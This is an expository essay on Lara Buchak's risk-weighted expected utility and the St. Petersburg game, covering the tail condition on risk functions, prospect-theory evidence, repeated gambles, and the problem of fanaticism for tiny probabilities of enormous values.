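# Risk-weighted expected utility and the St. Petersburg game

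## What are the St. Petersburg game and risk-weighted expected utility?

The St. Petersburg game is a gamble that mathematicians, economists and philosophers have argued about since the eighteenth century. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first head comes on toss n, the player wins a prize of 2^n: 2 for a head on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on without limit. To find the expected value of a gamble, one multiplies each prize by its probability and adds up the results. The chance that the first head comes on toss n is 1/2^n, so every possible length of game contributes exactly 1:

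(1/2)·2 + (1/4)·4 + (1/8)·8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum grows past every finite number, so the expected value is infinite. A player who cared only about expected value would pay any finite price to play once. Yet half of all plays pay 2, and three quarters pay no more than 4. According to *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, a study of how people price a version whose prizes start at $1, most people feel they should offer no more than a few dollars. A rule that looks sensible for ordinary bets therefore leads to a price that seems absurd. No single prize is infinite, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* points out that the result involves no logical contradiction.

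If the game stops after 20 tosses and pays nothing when no head has appeared, its expected value is 20. The top prize, a little over a million at odds of about one in a million, contributes as much to that figure as the prize of 2, which half of all players win. Raising the cap to 40 tosses doubles the expected value, and all of the increase comes from prizes that a player has less than a one-in-a-million chance of winning.

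### Bernoulli's answer and Menger's reply

Nicolaus Bernoulli posed the problem in a 1713 letter, using a die, and Gabriel Cramér simplified it to a coin in 1728. The game is named after the journal of the St. Petersburg academy, where Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli published his answer in 1738. Daniel argued that a gambler should consider the utility of money, or how much good it does its owner, and that extra money does less good the more one already has, which economists now call diminishing marginal utility. He proposed that utility grows as the logarithm of wealth. If one applies the logarithm to the prizes alone, the game's expected utility is the sum of ln(2^n)/2^n, which equals ln 4, so the game is worth exactly as much as a guaranteed prize of 4. Cramér had already suggested a similar solution using a square root instead of the logarithm.

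The mathematician Karl Menger saw in 1934 that this solution works only for the original prizes. If the prize for a first head on toss n is e^(2^n) instead of 2^n, its logarithm is 2^n, so the expected utility is again 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. These prizes grow very quickly, and the fifth is already about 79 trillion. The same argument works for any utility function with no upper bound, because for every n there is some prize with a utility of at least 2^n, and a game that offers those prizes has infinite expected utility. Only an upper bound on utility blocks this construction, which is why the economist Kenneth Arrow recommended one. However, when utility is close enough to the bound, any further gain adds almost nothing to it.

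Modern discussions therefore usually state the prizes directly in units of utility. That is harmless if there are goods whose value does not tail off, and there may well be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions days spent in Heaven. Another candidate is lives saved. The tenth sandwich is worth less than the first because the same person has to eat it, but the thousandth person rescued has as much to lose as the first and has not benefited from the earlier rescues. Someone who reasons this way has linear utility in lives, meaning that each extra life counts as much as the last, so Bernoulli's answer does not help her. She may still think it reckless to give up a thousand certain rescues for one play of the game with lives as prizes, since that play has only a 1 in 512 chance of saving at least as many. If she is right, the reason must be something other than the value of the outcomes.

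### How the theory values a gamble

In *Risk and Tradeoffs* (2014), the philosopher Lara Buchak describes two people who would both take a sure $50 over a coin flip for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob gets as much from the second $50 as from the first, but would rather be sure of getting something than risk getting nothing. Expected utility theory, which ranks gambles by their probability-weighted average utility, has to explain both choices the way it explains Alice's, by assuming that the second $50 adds less utility than the first. Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility (REU) adds a third ingredient to utilities and probabilities to account for preferences like Bob's.

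That ingredient is the risk function, r. It takes a probability between 0 and 1 and returns a number between 0 and 1, it increases as the probability increases, and it satisfies r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. To value a gamble with finitely many outcomes, one first puts the outcomes in order from worst to best, with utilities u₁, u₂, …, uₙ. Write Pᵢ for the probability of getting at least uᵢ. The calculation begins with the worst utility, which the gambler is sure to get, and adds each step up multiplied by r of the probability of getting at least that far:

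REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

When r(p) = p, risk-weighted expected utility is the same as ordinary expected utility. Suppose a fair coin toss pays 10 or 0, and utility equals the prize. The worst outcome contributes 0 and the step up to 10 has probability 1/2, so the toss is worth 10·r(1/2). The value is 5 if r(p) = p and 2.5 if r(p) = p², Buchak's usual example of a risk function.

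The same quantity can also take the more familiar shape of a weighted average of utilities. In the formula above, each uᵢ appears once with a plus sign, multiplied by r(Pᵢ), and once with a minus sign, multiplied by r(Pᵢ₊₁). Collecting terms gives

REU = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ, where wᵢ = r(Pᵢ) − r(Pᵢ₊₁)

and Pₙ₊₁ = 0. These decision weights add up to 1, as probabilities do. In the coin toss, r(p) = p² gives the 10 a weight of 1/4 and the 0 a weight of 3/4.

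A gamble with three outcomes makes the role of order easier to see. Buchak uses one that pays $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4 and $4 with probability 1/4. With linear utility and r(p) = p² the figures are:

| Prize | Probability | Probability of at least this prize | r of that probability | Decision weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
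| 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/16 |

The steps give 1 + (1/4)·1 + (1/16)·2 = 1.375, and the weights give the same total, which is below the expected value of 2. The two larger prizes are equally likely, but the 2 gets three times the weight of the 4 because it ranks lower. The gambler still considers them equally probable. If the two prizes were swapped, the event that now pays 4 would get the larger weight, but its probability would still be 1/4.

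### Risk aversion that is not about utility

The function p² is convex, so it gets steeper as p rises. Raising the chance of a prize from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.01 to r, whereas raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.19. A convex risk function thus gives extra weight to a gamble's worse outcomes, which Buchak considers to be what risk aversion properly is, whether or not utility is also curved. In *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, Buchak (2017) gives the example of a man choosing between a dull job with a certain utility of 4 and a start-up with a possible utility of anything from 1 to 7. The start-up has an expected utility of 4.01, so an expected utility maximizer joins it. With r(p) = p², its REU is only 3.10, so he keeps the dull job, even though he values each outcome the same as before.

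The risk function p² represents more than mild caution. Thoma and Weisberg (2017) note in *Risk writ large* that, with linear utility, it leads a person to refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299.

A single choice cannot show which kind of risk aversion a person has. Someone who maximizes expected utility, and for whom utility is the square root of money, also prices the toss for 10 or 0 at 2.5. The two accounts differ in the patterns of choice they allow. Buchak recounts a result by the economist Matthew Rabin, who proved that if an expected utility maximizer with diminishing marginal utility turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount at all. A utility function curved enough to explain caution over small sums therefore implies an absurd caution over large sums,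 which hardly anyone has.

The best-known pattern comes from the economist Maurice Allais, who described it in 1953. It consists of two choices:

- $1 million for certain, or a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- A 10% chance of $5 million, or an 11% chance of $1 million, with nothing otherwise in both cases.

Most people take the sure million in the first choice and the chance at $5 million in the second. No assignment of utilities makes both preferences consistent with expected utility theory. Both options in the first choice include an 89% chance of $1 million, and replacing it with an 89% chance of nothing in each gives the second choice. Under expected utility theory, this shared part can't affect which option is better, so anyone who prefers the sure million in the first choice must prefer the 11% chance of $1 million in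 the second.

Buchak's model assigns utilities of 0, 1 and 2 to $0, $1 million and $5 million, and sets r(p) = p². In the first choice, the sure million scores 1 and the gamble scores r(0.99)·1 + r(0.1)·1 = 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901, so the sure million ranks higher. In the second choice, a 10% chance of $5 million scores 0.01·2 = 0.02 and an 11% chance of $1 million scores r(0.11) = 0.0121, so the chance of the larger prize ranks higher. The result depends on how much one percentage point adds to r. Going from 99% to certainty adds 0.0199, while going from 10% to 11% adds 0.0021, less than a ninth as much.

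The utilities in this model are not linear, since five times the money brings only twice the utility. With r(p) = p², linear utilities would not work, because Allais's pattern appears only if $5 million has between 1.21 and 2.99 times the utility of $1 million. A somewhat more convex function, r(p) = p³, produces the pattern even with linear utilities of 0, 1 and 5. The sure million then has a value of 1, against about 0.974 for the alternative, and in the second choice the $5 million gamble has a value of 0.005, against about 0.0013 for the other gamble. So the risk function can produce the pattern without diminishing marginal utility, which cannot produce it on its own.

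Thoma and Weisberg doubt that the example supports the theory as well as it seems to. They argue that a million dollars is not a final outcome, because life with a million can still go well or badly, and that Buchak's theory, unlike expected utility theory, gives different answers depending on whether one groups these possibilities into a single outcome. When they replace each sum of money with a bell curve of possible utilities, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the first preference reverses, with the gamble scoring about 0.900 and the "safe" million about 0.887. Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, answers that lopsided curves are more realistic and can restore the pattern. She adds that people asked about Allais's choices take the million at face value, as a good they are certain to have. The second answer seems stronger, though it makes the example an idealized case rather than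 a model of real decisions about money. The difficulty does not arise for the St. Petersburg game as long as the prizes are amounts of utility.

### Quiggin, Buchak and what the theory is for

The economist John Quiggin published the formula in 1982, before Buchak used it, under the name anticipated utility. His theory began the family that economists call rank-dependent utility, in which an outcome's weight depends on its rank in the gamble as well as its probability. Quiggin took the probabilities as given, while Buchak derives a person's own probabilities from her preferences, separately from her attitude to risk. That difference hardly matters with a fair coin, but the difference in the theories' purpose does. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, says the two theories are formally identical but differ in interpretation, since Quiggin's is descriptive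 and Buchak's is normative. A descriptive theory succeeds if people choose as it predicts. Buchak has to show that choosing this way is a reasonable means to one's ends, which cannot be established by surveying how people answer Allais's questions.

Her view of means and ends also explains a condition on r. The basic definition in *Risk and Tradeoffs* requires only that r never decrease, which ensures that a better chance of a good outcome never makes a gamble worse. Her book *Risk and Rationality* (2013) requires r to be strictly increasing. Her reason, as Easwaran reports it, is that improving any possible outcome must make the gamble better, though not necessarily in proportion to the outcome's probability. If r is flat between Pᵢ₊₁ and Pᵢ, then wᵢ is zero, and outcome i can be improved without improving the gamble. In the extreme case, where r is 0 for every probability below 1, a coin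 toss for 10 or 0 and a coin toss for a million or 0 are both worth nothing. A risk function that treats all sufficiently small probabilities as zero also violates this condition. But the condition sets no minimum on how much an improvement must count, so r can make the weight of an unlikely prize as small as one likes, provided it stays above zero.

Applying REU to the St. Petersburg game requires extending the theory. Buchak supports her formula with a representation theorem, which proves that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms ranks gambles by REU, with a single probability function and a single risk function. The appendix to *Risk and Tradeoffs* defines these gambles as having finitely many outcomes, so the theorem does not cover the St. Petersburg game, which has infinitely many. The obvious extension is to allow infinitely many terms in the sum of weighted steps. The original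 definition covers every capped version of the game, and the REU of these versions never falls as the cap rises, because a higher cap can only improve the gamble. The extended theory takes the limit of these values as the value of the full game. Whether that limit is finite depends on the shape of r near zero.

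## When does the risk function make the game's value finite?

The worst result in the St. Petersburg game is a prize of 2, which the player is sure to get. From there the prizes rise in steps, from 2 to 4, from 4 to 8, and in general from 2^k to 2^(k+1), so step k has size 2^k. The player gets past that step only if the first k tosses all land tails, which has probability 1/2^k. With linear utility, the REU of the game is therefore

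REU = 2 + 2·r(1/2) + 4·r(1/4) + 8·r(1/8) + … = 2 + Σ 2^k · r(2^−k), summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

If r(p) = p, every term in the sum is 1 and the value is infinite again. If r(p) = p², term k is 2^k/4^k = 1/2^k. These terms add to 1, and the minimum payoff of 2 brings the game's value to 3. More generally, r(p) = p^a with a above 1 produces a geometric series, and the game's value is 2 + 1/(2^(a−1) − 1). The table compares this value with the value the same person puts on a coin toss for 10 or nothing.

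| Exponent a | Value of a toss for 10 or 0 | Value of the St. Petersburg game |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.50 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 3.54 | about 4.41 |
| 1.1 | 4.67 | about 15.9 |
| 1.01 | 4.97 | about 146 |
| 1 | 5 | infinite |

Someone whose risk function has an exponent of 1.01 values ordinary coin tosses almost exactly as an expected utility maximizer does, but she gives the St. Petersburg game a finite value.

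### The tail condition

The value is finite exactly when the sum of 2^k · r(2^−k) is finite. This tail condition depends only on the values of r at very small probabilities. Changing r for every probability above one in a million alters just the first 19 terms, which cannot change whether the sum is finite.

Each term is the ratio r(p)/p at p = 2^−k, which measures how much the risk function shrinks a small probability. The ratio has to approach zero as p does, and it has to do so fast enough for the terms to have a finite sum. An equivalent condition is that the integral

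∫ r(p)/p² dp, taken over p from 0 to 1,

is finite. To see why, split the range at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Between 2^−(k+1) and 2^−k, the integral of 1/p² is 2^k. Since r never decreases, this piece of the full integral lies between 2^k · r(2^−(k+1)) and 2^k · r(2^−k). Adding up the pieces puts the integral somewhere between half the sum and the sum plus 1, so the two are finite or infinite together. The integral makes no mention of coins, and the same test applies to any gamble in which the chance of winning more than x falls in proportion to 1/x.

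### Why convexity is the wrong test

A convex risk function represents risk aversion, but some convex functions other than r(p) = p still give the game infinite value. One example is (p + p²)/2. The REU formula is linear in r, so the value under this function is the average of the values under p and p², which are infinity and 3, and is therefore infinite. The value stays infinite even when p has a much smaller weight, as in 0.001p + 0.999p². Both functions have a positive slope at zero. As p approaches zero, r(p)/p falls toward that slope, so the sum contains infinitely many terms at least that large.

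A slope of zero at p = 0 still doesn't guarantee a finite value. The function p/(1 − ln p) is convex and has zero slope there, but its ratio r(p)/p at 2^−k is 1/(1 + k·ln 2). These terms shrink like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …, so their sum is infinite, though it grows extremely slowly. If the prizes stop growing after 1,000 tails in a row, the game is worth about 11, and if they stop growing after a million, it is worth about 21. Squaring the denominator makes the value finite, and with p/(1 − ln p)² the full game is worth about 3.05.

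Convexity is not necessary for a finite value either. The function 3p² − 2p³ is convex up to p = 1/2 and concave above it. Someone with this risk function values a 90% chance of 10 at 9.72, which is more than its expected value of 9. But near zero the function behaves like 3p², so the game has a finite value of 2 + 3 − 2/3 = 13/3.

The value is finite if r(p) ≤ C·p^(1+d) near zero, for some constant C and some d above 0, because the terms then shrink at least as fast as those of a decreasing geometric series. The function p/(1 − ln p)² meets the tail condition but not this stronger one.

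Buchak's requirements on r do not include the tail condition, so her theory allows but does not require the ordinary judgment that the game is worth only a finite amount. Two people can both be risk-averse in her sense, have the same linear utility and satisfy all of her axioms, yet one would pay at most 3 for the game and the other would pay any price.

### Curved utility and the evidence about people

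Suppose now that utility is x^α instead of x, and that r(p) behaves like p^γ for small p. Step k is then worth (2^α − 1)·2^(αk) in utility, and its weight is roughly 2^(−γk). The value is finite exactly when α < γ, because only then does the product shrink from one step to the next. With linear utility, α = 1 and the condition becomes γ > 1.

Blavatskyy's *Back to the St. Petersburg Paradox?* (2005) derived this condition for cumulative prospect theory, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's account of how people actually choose. For gambles without losses, that theory has the same rank-dependent form as Buchak's, but its weighting function usually exaggerates small probabilities. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimate of γ = 0.61, a probability of 0.001 gets a weight of about 0.0145. Their estimate of α is 0.88, so the utility function is only slightly curved and the game's value is infinite.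 Of the estimates Blavatskyy lists from eight experimental studies, six violate the condition. The exceptions are Camerer and Ho, with α = 0.37 and γ = 0.56, and Wu and Gonzalez, with α = 0.52 and γ = 0.71.

*Cumulative prospect theory and the St. Petersburg paradox* (Rieger and Wang 2006) shows that cumulative prospect theory can assign infinite value even to gambles with finite expected value. The problem therefore can't be dismissed on the grounds that nobody can really offer a gamble with infinite expected value. Expected utility theory with a concave utility function always gives a finite value to gambles with finite expected value, but cumulative prospect theory guarantees this only if α < γ. For example, a prize of at least 1 whose chance of exceeding x is x^−1.2 has an expected value of 6, but Tversky and Kahneman's estimates give it an infinite subjective value. Rieger and Wang apply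 the weighting function to the probability of getting at most a given prize, whereas Buchak's r applies to the probability of getting at least that much. Their γ therefore describes the weighting function near 1, which corresponds to r near 0, and the inequality is the same. The estimates from five of the seven studies in their table violate it.

Tversky and Kahneman's parameter estimates still imply far too high a price when the prizes are capped. Sejdiu (2019), in *Paradoxes, Prices, and Preferences*, calculates that someone with those parameters would pay $2,899.88 for a version with a top prize of about $1 billion, about 93 times its expected value of $31. Sejdiu also cites an experiment with real payments in which people typically bid less than twice the smallest prize on capped games. With r(p) = p² and linear utility, the version capped at about $1 billion is worth $3 to the nearest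 cent.

To repair the descriptive theory, Rieger and Wang propose a cubic weighting function with a finite slope at both ends. This makes γ equal to 1, so any α below 1 is enough to make the game's value finite. Pfiffelmann's *How to solve the St Petersburg Paradox in Rank-Dependent Models?* objects that the earlier repairs leave the theory unable to explain why people buy both lottery tickets and insurance. It recommends a finite slope at zero and weighting strong enough to outweigh the curvature of utility. Neither repair works when utility is linear and the slope at zero is positive, for the same reason that (p + p²)/2 fails.

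Sejdiu and Maik Dierkes, in a co-authored chapter, describe a further difficulty involving the common ratio effect, another of Allais's patterns. When people choose between $3,000 with probability p and $6,000 with probability p/2, most take the likelier prize if p is 0.9 and the larger one if p is 0.002. With linear utility, taking the larger prize means that r(p/2) is more than half of r(p), so the ratio r(p)/p rises when p is halved. If people made this choice at every small p, the ratio would keep rising as p shrank, but the tail condition requires it to fall to zero. The same argument works for utility x^α, with r(p)/p^α as the ratio.

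Sejdiu extends the conflict to all continuous, strictly increasing weighting and utility functions, assuming that the effect persists however large the prizes are. One step in the proof, that the game's value must be infinite in a certain borderline case, is false. That case includes the weighting function p/(1 − ln p)² with linear utility, which gives a value of about 3.05. The conflict for power utilities does not depend on that step.

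Sejdiu concludes in the thesis that the weighting function must jump at zero, so that even the tiniest chance gets some fixed minimum weight. With a jump of 0.1, a slope of 0.8 and utility x^0.7, Sejdiu prices the game at $5.89. This finite price seems to be an artifact of how the chapter adds up the infinite sum. In any capped game, the extra 0.1 of weight goes to the top prize, and with a cap of about $1 billion the price is more than $40 million. The full game has no top prize, so that weight drops out of the calculation. Buchak's step-by-step formula keeps the weight and gives an infinite value. It would be very odd to pay $40 million for the capped game and less than $6 for the full one, which is at least as good however the coin lands.

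A better response is to deny that people favor the larger prize at every small probability. The experiment used p = 0.002, so it didn't test probabilities as small as one in a billion. al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2010), in *Probability Weighting Functions*, treat it as an established fact that people exaggerate small probabilities but ignore very small ones. A weighting function can represent both tendencies if it lies above p at one in a thousand but falls much faster than p closer to zero. Such a function can meet the tail condition. al-Nowaihi, Dhami and Zhu (2015), in *Rank dependent expected utility theory explains the St. Petersburg paradox*, conclude that the rank-dependent family can explain the low prices people offer.

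This evidence about how people choose doesn't establish how they should choose, and Buchak's convex risk functions never weight a small chance above its probability. But the common ratio effect somewhat weakens the case for her theory, because part of its appeal is that it makes sense of choices like Allais's. With linear utility, a convex r always favors the likelier of two prizes with equal expected value, so it cannot reproduce the choice most people make at p = 0.002. Someone who finds that choice reasonable needs a different risk function or utility function.

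### Playing more than once

The value of 3 applies to a single play considered on its own. With r(p) = p², two plays taken as a package are worth about 7.13, or 3.57 each, because a good result in one play can offset a poor result in the other. The value per play keeps rising as the package grows. A theorem of William Feller implies that the total winnings from N plays are close to N·log₂N with high probability when N is large. For large enough N, the chance of winning at least half that amount is therefore above 1/2, so the REU per play is at least r(1/2)·(log₂N)/2. This bound grows without limit for any strictly increasing r. With r(p) = p², then, someone who would not pay 4 for one play would pay 100 per play for a large enough package.

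For ordinary gambles the effect has a ceiling, since the REU per gamble approaches the expected utility as the number of gambles grows. Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, bases an objection to Buchak's theory on this fact. The economist Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Someone who maximizes REU with linear utility and r(p) = p² would make the same choices. A single bet is worth −100 + (1/4)·300 = −25, while a hundred together are worth more than $4,000. Any package of three or more has a positive value.

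Thoma objects that nobody faces only one risky choice. People repeatedly choose investments, restaurants and ways of getting to work. Her argument assumes resolute choice, which means picking the best plan at the outset and sticking to it. It also assumes that a rational person should try to choose as she would if she had all of her life's decisions in view. Given both assumptions, Samuelson's colleague should accept each bet, because each belongs to a long series that he would accept as a whole. More generally, a risk-averse REU maximizer should treat small gambles almost exactly as expected utility theory recommends, so the examples that made REU theory attractive no longer support it.

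A defender could drop either assumption. A person who considers each bet separately can keep refusing them. But Thoma replies that the same risk function would then fit a wide range of behavior, depending on how many choices the person considers together. It would no longer describe the steady attitude to risk that Buchak intends it to describe, and it would offer little guidance.

In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson accepts much of the mathematics but disputes what it shows. If r is continuous and one option has a higher expected value than another, REU favors the first when the choice is repeated enough times, and a long enough run of other gambles has a similar effect. But when two options have equal expected value, a risk-averse person prefers the safer one however often the choice recurs. However many other gambles she faces, some choices have stakes high enough for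 the theories to give different verdicts, and these are often the most important ones, such as whether to start a war. And if she decides by predicting her later choices instead of following a plan, the long-run argument doesn't cover the last decisions of her life, because no long run of gambles follows them.

The number of repetitions needed depends on the person and the gamble. Wilkinson compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1% chance of curing 101 people, and says that with r(p) = p² the risky option has the higher REU after 11 repetitions. That figure is far too low. Eleven attempts have only about a 10.5% chance of curing anyone, and their REU is about 1.1, against 11 for the safe option. The risky option needs roughly 320,000 repetitions to overtake the safe one, which strengthens Wilkinson's case because no donor makes that many similar choices. Thoma's argument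 works well for Samuelson's bet, where three repetitions are enough, but poorly for gambles that depend on small chances of large gains.

The St. Petersburg game is an extreme gamble of that kind. Wilkinson's theorems don't cover it as a later gamble, because they assume that later gambles have bounded variance, but one can still calculate what a single play is worth to someone who faces many ordinary risks. Suppose she has r(p) = p² and will also toss a fair coin 10,000 times, with each toss paying 2 or nothing. Adding one play of the game to those tosses raises her total REU by about 7, compared with 3 for the game alone. The increase grows with the logarithm of the spread in her other winnings, so she would need to face around a trillion such tosses for the play to be worth about 20 to her.

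## Does a finite value for the game mean that fanaticism is avoided?

Fanaticism is the view that, for any sure good and any probability above zero, some finite prize at that probability is better than the sure good. Expected value theory implies fanaticism whenever value has no upper limit. REU with r(p) = p² also implies it when utility has no upper limit, even though it values the St. Petersburg game at only 3. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023), which calls fanaticism "recklessness", gives a short proof. If nothing has a utility of 0, a gamble that pays y with probability p and otherwise nothing has an REU of r(p)·u(y). If r is strictly increasing, r(p) is above zero. If utility also has no upper bound, some y has a utility greater than that of the sure good divided by r(p), and the gamble with that prize is better than the sure good.

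Risk aversion only changes how large a prize must be for a tiny chance of it to be preferred to a sure good. With linear utility, an expected value maximizer prefers a one-in-a-million chance of the prize once it is more than 10^6 times as large as the sure good. With r(p) = p², the prize must be more than 10^12 times as large. With r(p) = p/(1 − ln p)², which gives the game a value of about 3.05, it must be only about 220 million times as large.

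The finite price is compatible with fanaticism because the tail condition compares r only with a fixed list of prizes, which double at each toss. With fanaticism, the prize can depend on the probability, so however small r(p) is, some prize is large enough to compensate for it.

### Larger prizes

By the same reasoning, the game's value becomes infinite again if a first head on toss n pays 4^n instead of 2^n. The lowest prize is then 4, and step k, from 4^k to 4^(k+1), has size 3·4^k. With r(p) = p², the step's weight is 1/4^k, so every step adds 3 and the total is infinite. If the prizes stop growing after 20 tails in a row, the game is worth 64, and each further tail allowed adds another 3.

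A more convex function such as p³ gives this version a finite value, but the value is infinite again if the prizes are 8^n. For any strictly increasing r, one can choose prizes so that step k is at least 1/r(2^−k), and every step then adds at least 1. Like Menger's construction against Bernoulli's logarithm, this works as long as utility has no upper bound.

Infinite values also make it hard to compare games. A game that pays 4^n + 1 is plainly better than one that pays 4^n, yet with r(p) = p² both have infinite REU. Easwaran deals with such cases by comparing gambles directly. Let U(w) be the utility that the first gamble has probability w of reaching, let V(w) be the same for the second, and let r′ be the slope of the risk function. The first gamble is better if

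∫ [U(w) − V(w)] · r′(w) dw, taken over w from 0 to 1,

is positive. The rule subtracts the gambles rank by rank before adding anything up, so infinite totals need not get in the way. Easwaran states it for continuous gambles, in which no single outcome has a positive probability, but the integral also makes sense for coin games. The game with the extra 1 is ahead by 1 at every rank, so the integral is 1 and that game wins.

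The rule does not rank every pair of gambles. Suppose we change the game that pays 4^n by raising every odd-numbered prize by half and cutting every even-numbered prize by half. With r(p) = p², the changes contribute +1.5, −1.5, +1.5, −1.5 and so on. Their running total alternates between 1.5 and 0 without converging, so the rule cannot rank the new game against the original. The rule also does not reduce fanaticism. A one-in-a-million chance of playing the 4^n game still has infinite REU, so it beats any finite sure good.

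### When the prizes are losses

Now suppose that the player loses 2^n instead of winning it. She is sure to lose at least 2, and with probability 1/2^k she loses more than 2^k. In REU, the worst outcomes with total probability q get a total weight of 1 − r(1 − q), so the game's value is

REU = −2 − Σ 2^k · (1 − r(1 − 2^−k)), summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

A convex risk function never lies above p, so r(1 − q) is at most 1 − q, and the weight of the worst outcomes is at least q. Every term in the sum is therefore at least 1, so the value is minus infinity for every convex r. With r(p) = p², the terms approach 2 because the player weights the rarest disasters at almost double their probability.

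This strengthens negative fanaticism, the verdict that any sure loss is better than a tiny probability of some sufficiently large finite loss. Under r(p) = p², a one-in-a-million loss gets a weight of about two in a million. A person with linear utility will therefore accept a sure loss of 1 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of losing slightly more than 500,000. An expected value maximizer would do so only if the possible loss exceeded a million. The person with r(p) = p² will give up a sure gain of 1 for a one-in-a-million chance of a prize only if the prize exceeds a trillion.

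If a further coin toss decides whether the player wins or loses 2^n, the game has no expected value, because the expected gains and expected losses are both infinite. With r(p) = p², the risk-weighted gains have a finite total but the risk-weighted losses do not, so the REU is minus infinity. An agent with this risk function would pay any finite amount to avoid the game, even though every possible gain is matched by an equally likely loss of the same size.

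Some risk functions give both versions of the game a finite value. With 3p² − 2p³, which is concave above 1/2, the game is worth 13/3 when the player wins 2^n and −13/3 when she loses it. But this function gives a one-in-a-million disaster a weight of about three in a trillion, which is not what people usually mean by risk aversion. It is also still fanatical about both gains and losses, because it is strictly increasing.

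### Ignoring the smallest probabilities

The proof that REU is fanatical fails if r(p) can be zero for some p above zero. Buchak raises this possibility in *Risk and Rationality* when she discusses the St. Petersburg game, though Beckstead and Thomas point out that she does not endorse it. A simple example is

r(p) = max(0, (p − e)/(1 − e)), with e = 2^−10, or 1/1,024.

Someone with this risk function leaves out the best 1/1,024 of a gamble's outcomes and takes the expected value of the rest. In the St. Petersburg game, she leaves out the plays that begin with ten tails. The other ten prizes contribute 1 each, and dividing their total by 1,023/1,024 gives a value of about 10.01. With prizes of 4^n the value is 2,048, and it stays finite however fast the prizes grow, because only the first ten count. A prize with a probability of 1/1,024 or less is worth nothing to her, so she is not fanatical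 about gains.

The drawback is that she ignores some real improvements. If the casino multiplies every prize after the tenth by a million, she is indifferent to the change. The improved game stochastically dominates the original, meaning it gives at least as high a probability of reaching every level of utility and a higher probability for some levels. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, describes it as fairly uncontroversial that a dominating gamble is better, even among people who reject other parts of expected utility theory. Buchak's own account of rational means and ends also requires every possible improvement to count for something.

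Beckstead and Thomas repair this with a view they call tail discounting. One sets aside the best and worst outcomes of each gamble, up to some threshold probability at each end, and compares the expected values of what remains, using the outcomes set aside only to break ties. In terms of REU, r is infinitesimally close to 0 below the threshold and infinitesimally close to 1 at the other end, where an infinitesimal is a positive number smaller than any ordinary positive fraction. For gambles with finitely many outcomes, this restores the verdict that every improvement makes a gamble better. Breaking ties between St. Petersburg games requires a further rule, such as Easwaran's, because the outcomes set aside can have infinite expected value in both games.

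Tail discounting is incompatible with a convex risk function. If the threshold is 1/1,024, tail discounting requires r(1,023/1,024) to be even closer to 1 than 1,023/1,024, which is the highest value a convex r can take there. Someone who is risk-averse in Buchak's sense gives the worst 1/1,024 of outcomes at least their full probability as weight, while tail discounting gives them almost none. She could discount only the best outcomes, which is compatible with convexity and avoids fanaticism about gains. But if losses can be bad without limit, she would remain negatively fanatical, as she would with any convex r. REU therefore can't represent someone who is risk-averse throughout and avoids both kinds of fanaticism, unless it also limits how bad outcomes can be.

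### The price of avoiding fanaticism

Beckstead and Thomas show that the difficulty extends well beyond REU. In their story, a dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers him ten years with probability 0.999, then a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the payoff by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, his chance of living any longer is less than 1 in 10^21.

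Any theory must therefore accept one of three things:

- Recklessness, which allows the man to end up with the last ticket.
- Timidity, on which a slight drop in probability sometimes outweighs any increase in the payoff, however strictly one defines "slight."
- Non-transitivity, on which each trade can be an improvement even though the last ticket is not better than the first.

With linear utility and r(p) = p², each trade multiplies the ticket's REU by 9.98, so the man makes all 50,000. With the risk function that vanishes below 1/1,024, he stops after 6,927 trades, which still looks reckless because by then his chance of getting anything is about 1/1,023. Beckstead and Thomas note that thresholds have this problem in general, because long shots just above a threshold are hardly less objectionable than those just below. The man would give up a sure good for a 1/1,023 chance of something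 slightly more than a million times as large, but he would refuse a 1/1,024 chance of any prize, however large.

Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, poses a dilemma for REU: the theory is fanatical unless r discounts sufficiently small probabilities to zero, and if r does, the theory faces the objections that other philosophers have raised to all such discounting. One of the objections Baker lists is that discounting treats a near-certain penny combined with a tiny probability of doom as simply a penny. This objection does not apply to a convex r, which gives doom at least its full probability. Another is that discounting must either violate dominance or expose a person to a series of trades that leaves her worse off. The risk function that vanishes near zero violates dominance, as the casino example shows. The dilemma is therefore real, though its second half is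 less damaging to risk-averse versions of REU than Baker's list suggests.

The other way to be timid is to put an upper bound on utility. That makes REU non-fanatical about gains for any r, but Buchak writes that a bound "seems ad hoc." Her theory also makes the bound harder to justify. An expected utility maximizer can present it as extreme caution, but REU already represents caution by r, so Beckstead and Thomas argue that the bound is more naturally a claim about how good outcomes can be. They illustrate the consequences with a coin toss in which one option gives 10^10 years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails, while the other gives 10^80 years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10^10 years is close enough to the bound, the first option is better, because the extra second outweighs all the extra years. They find a lower bound, which would prevent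 negative fanaticism, even less plausible, since further years of suffering do not seem to become less bad.

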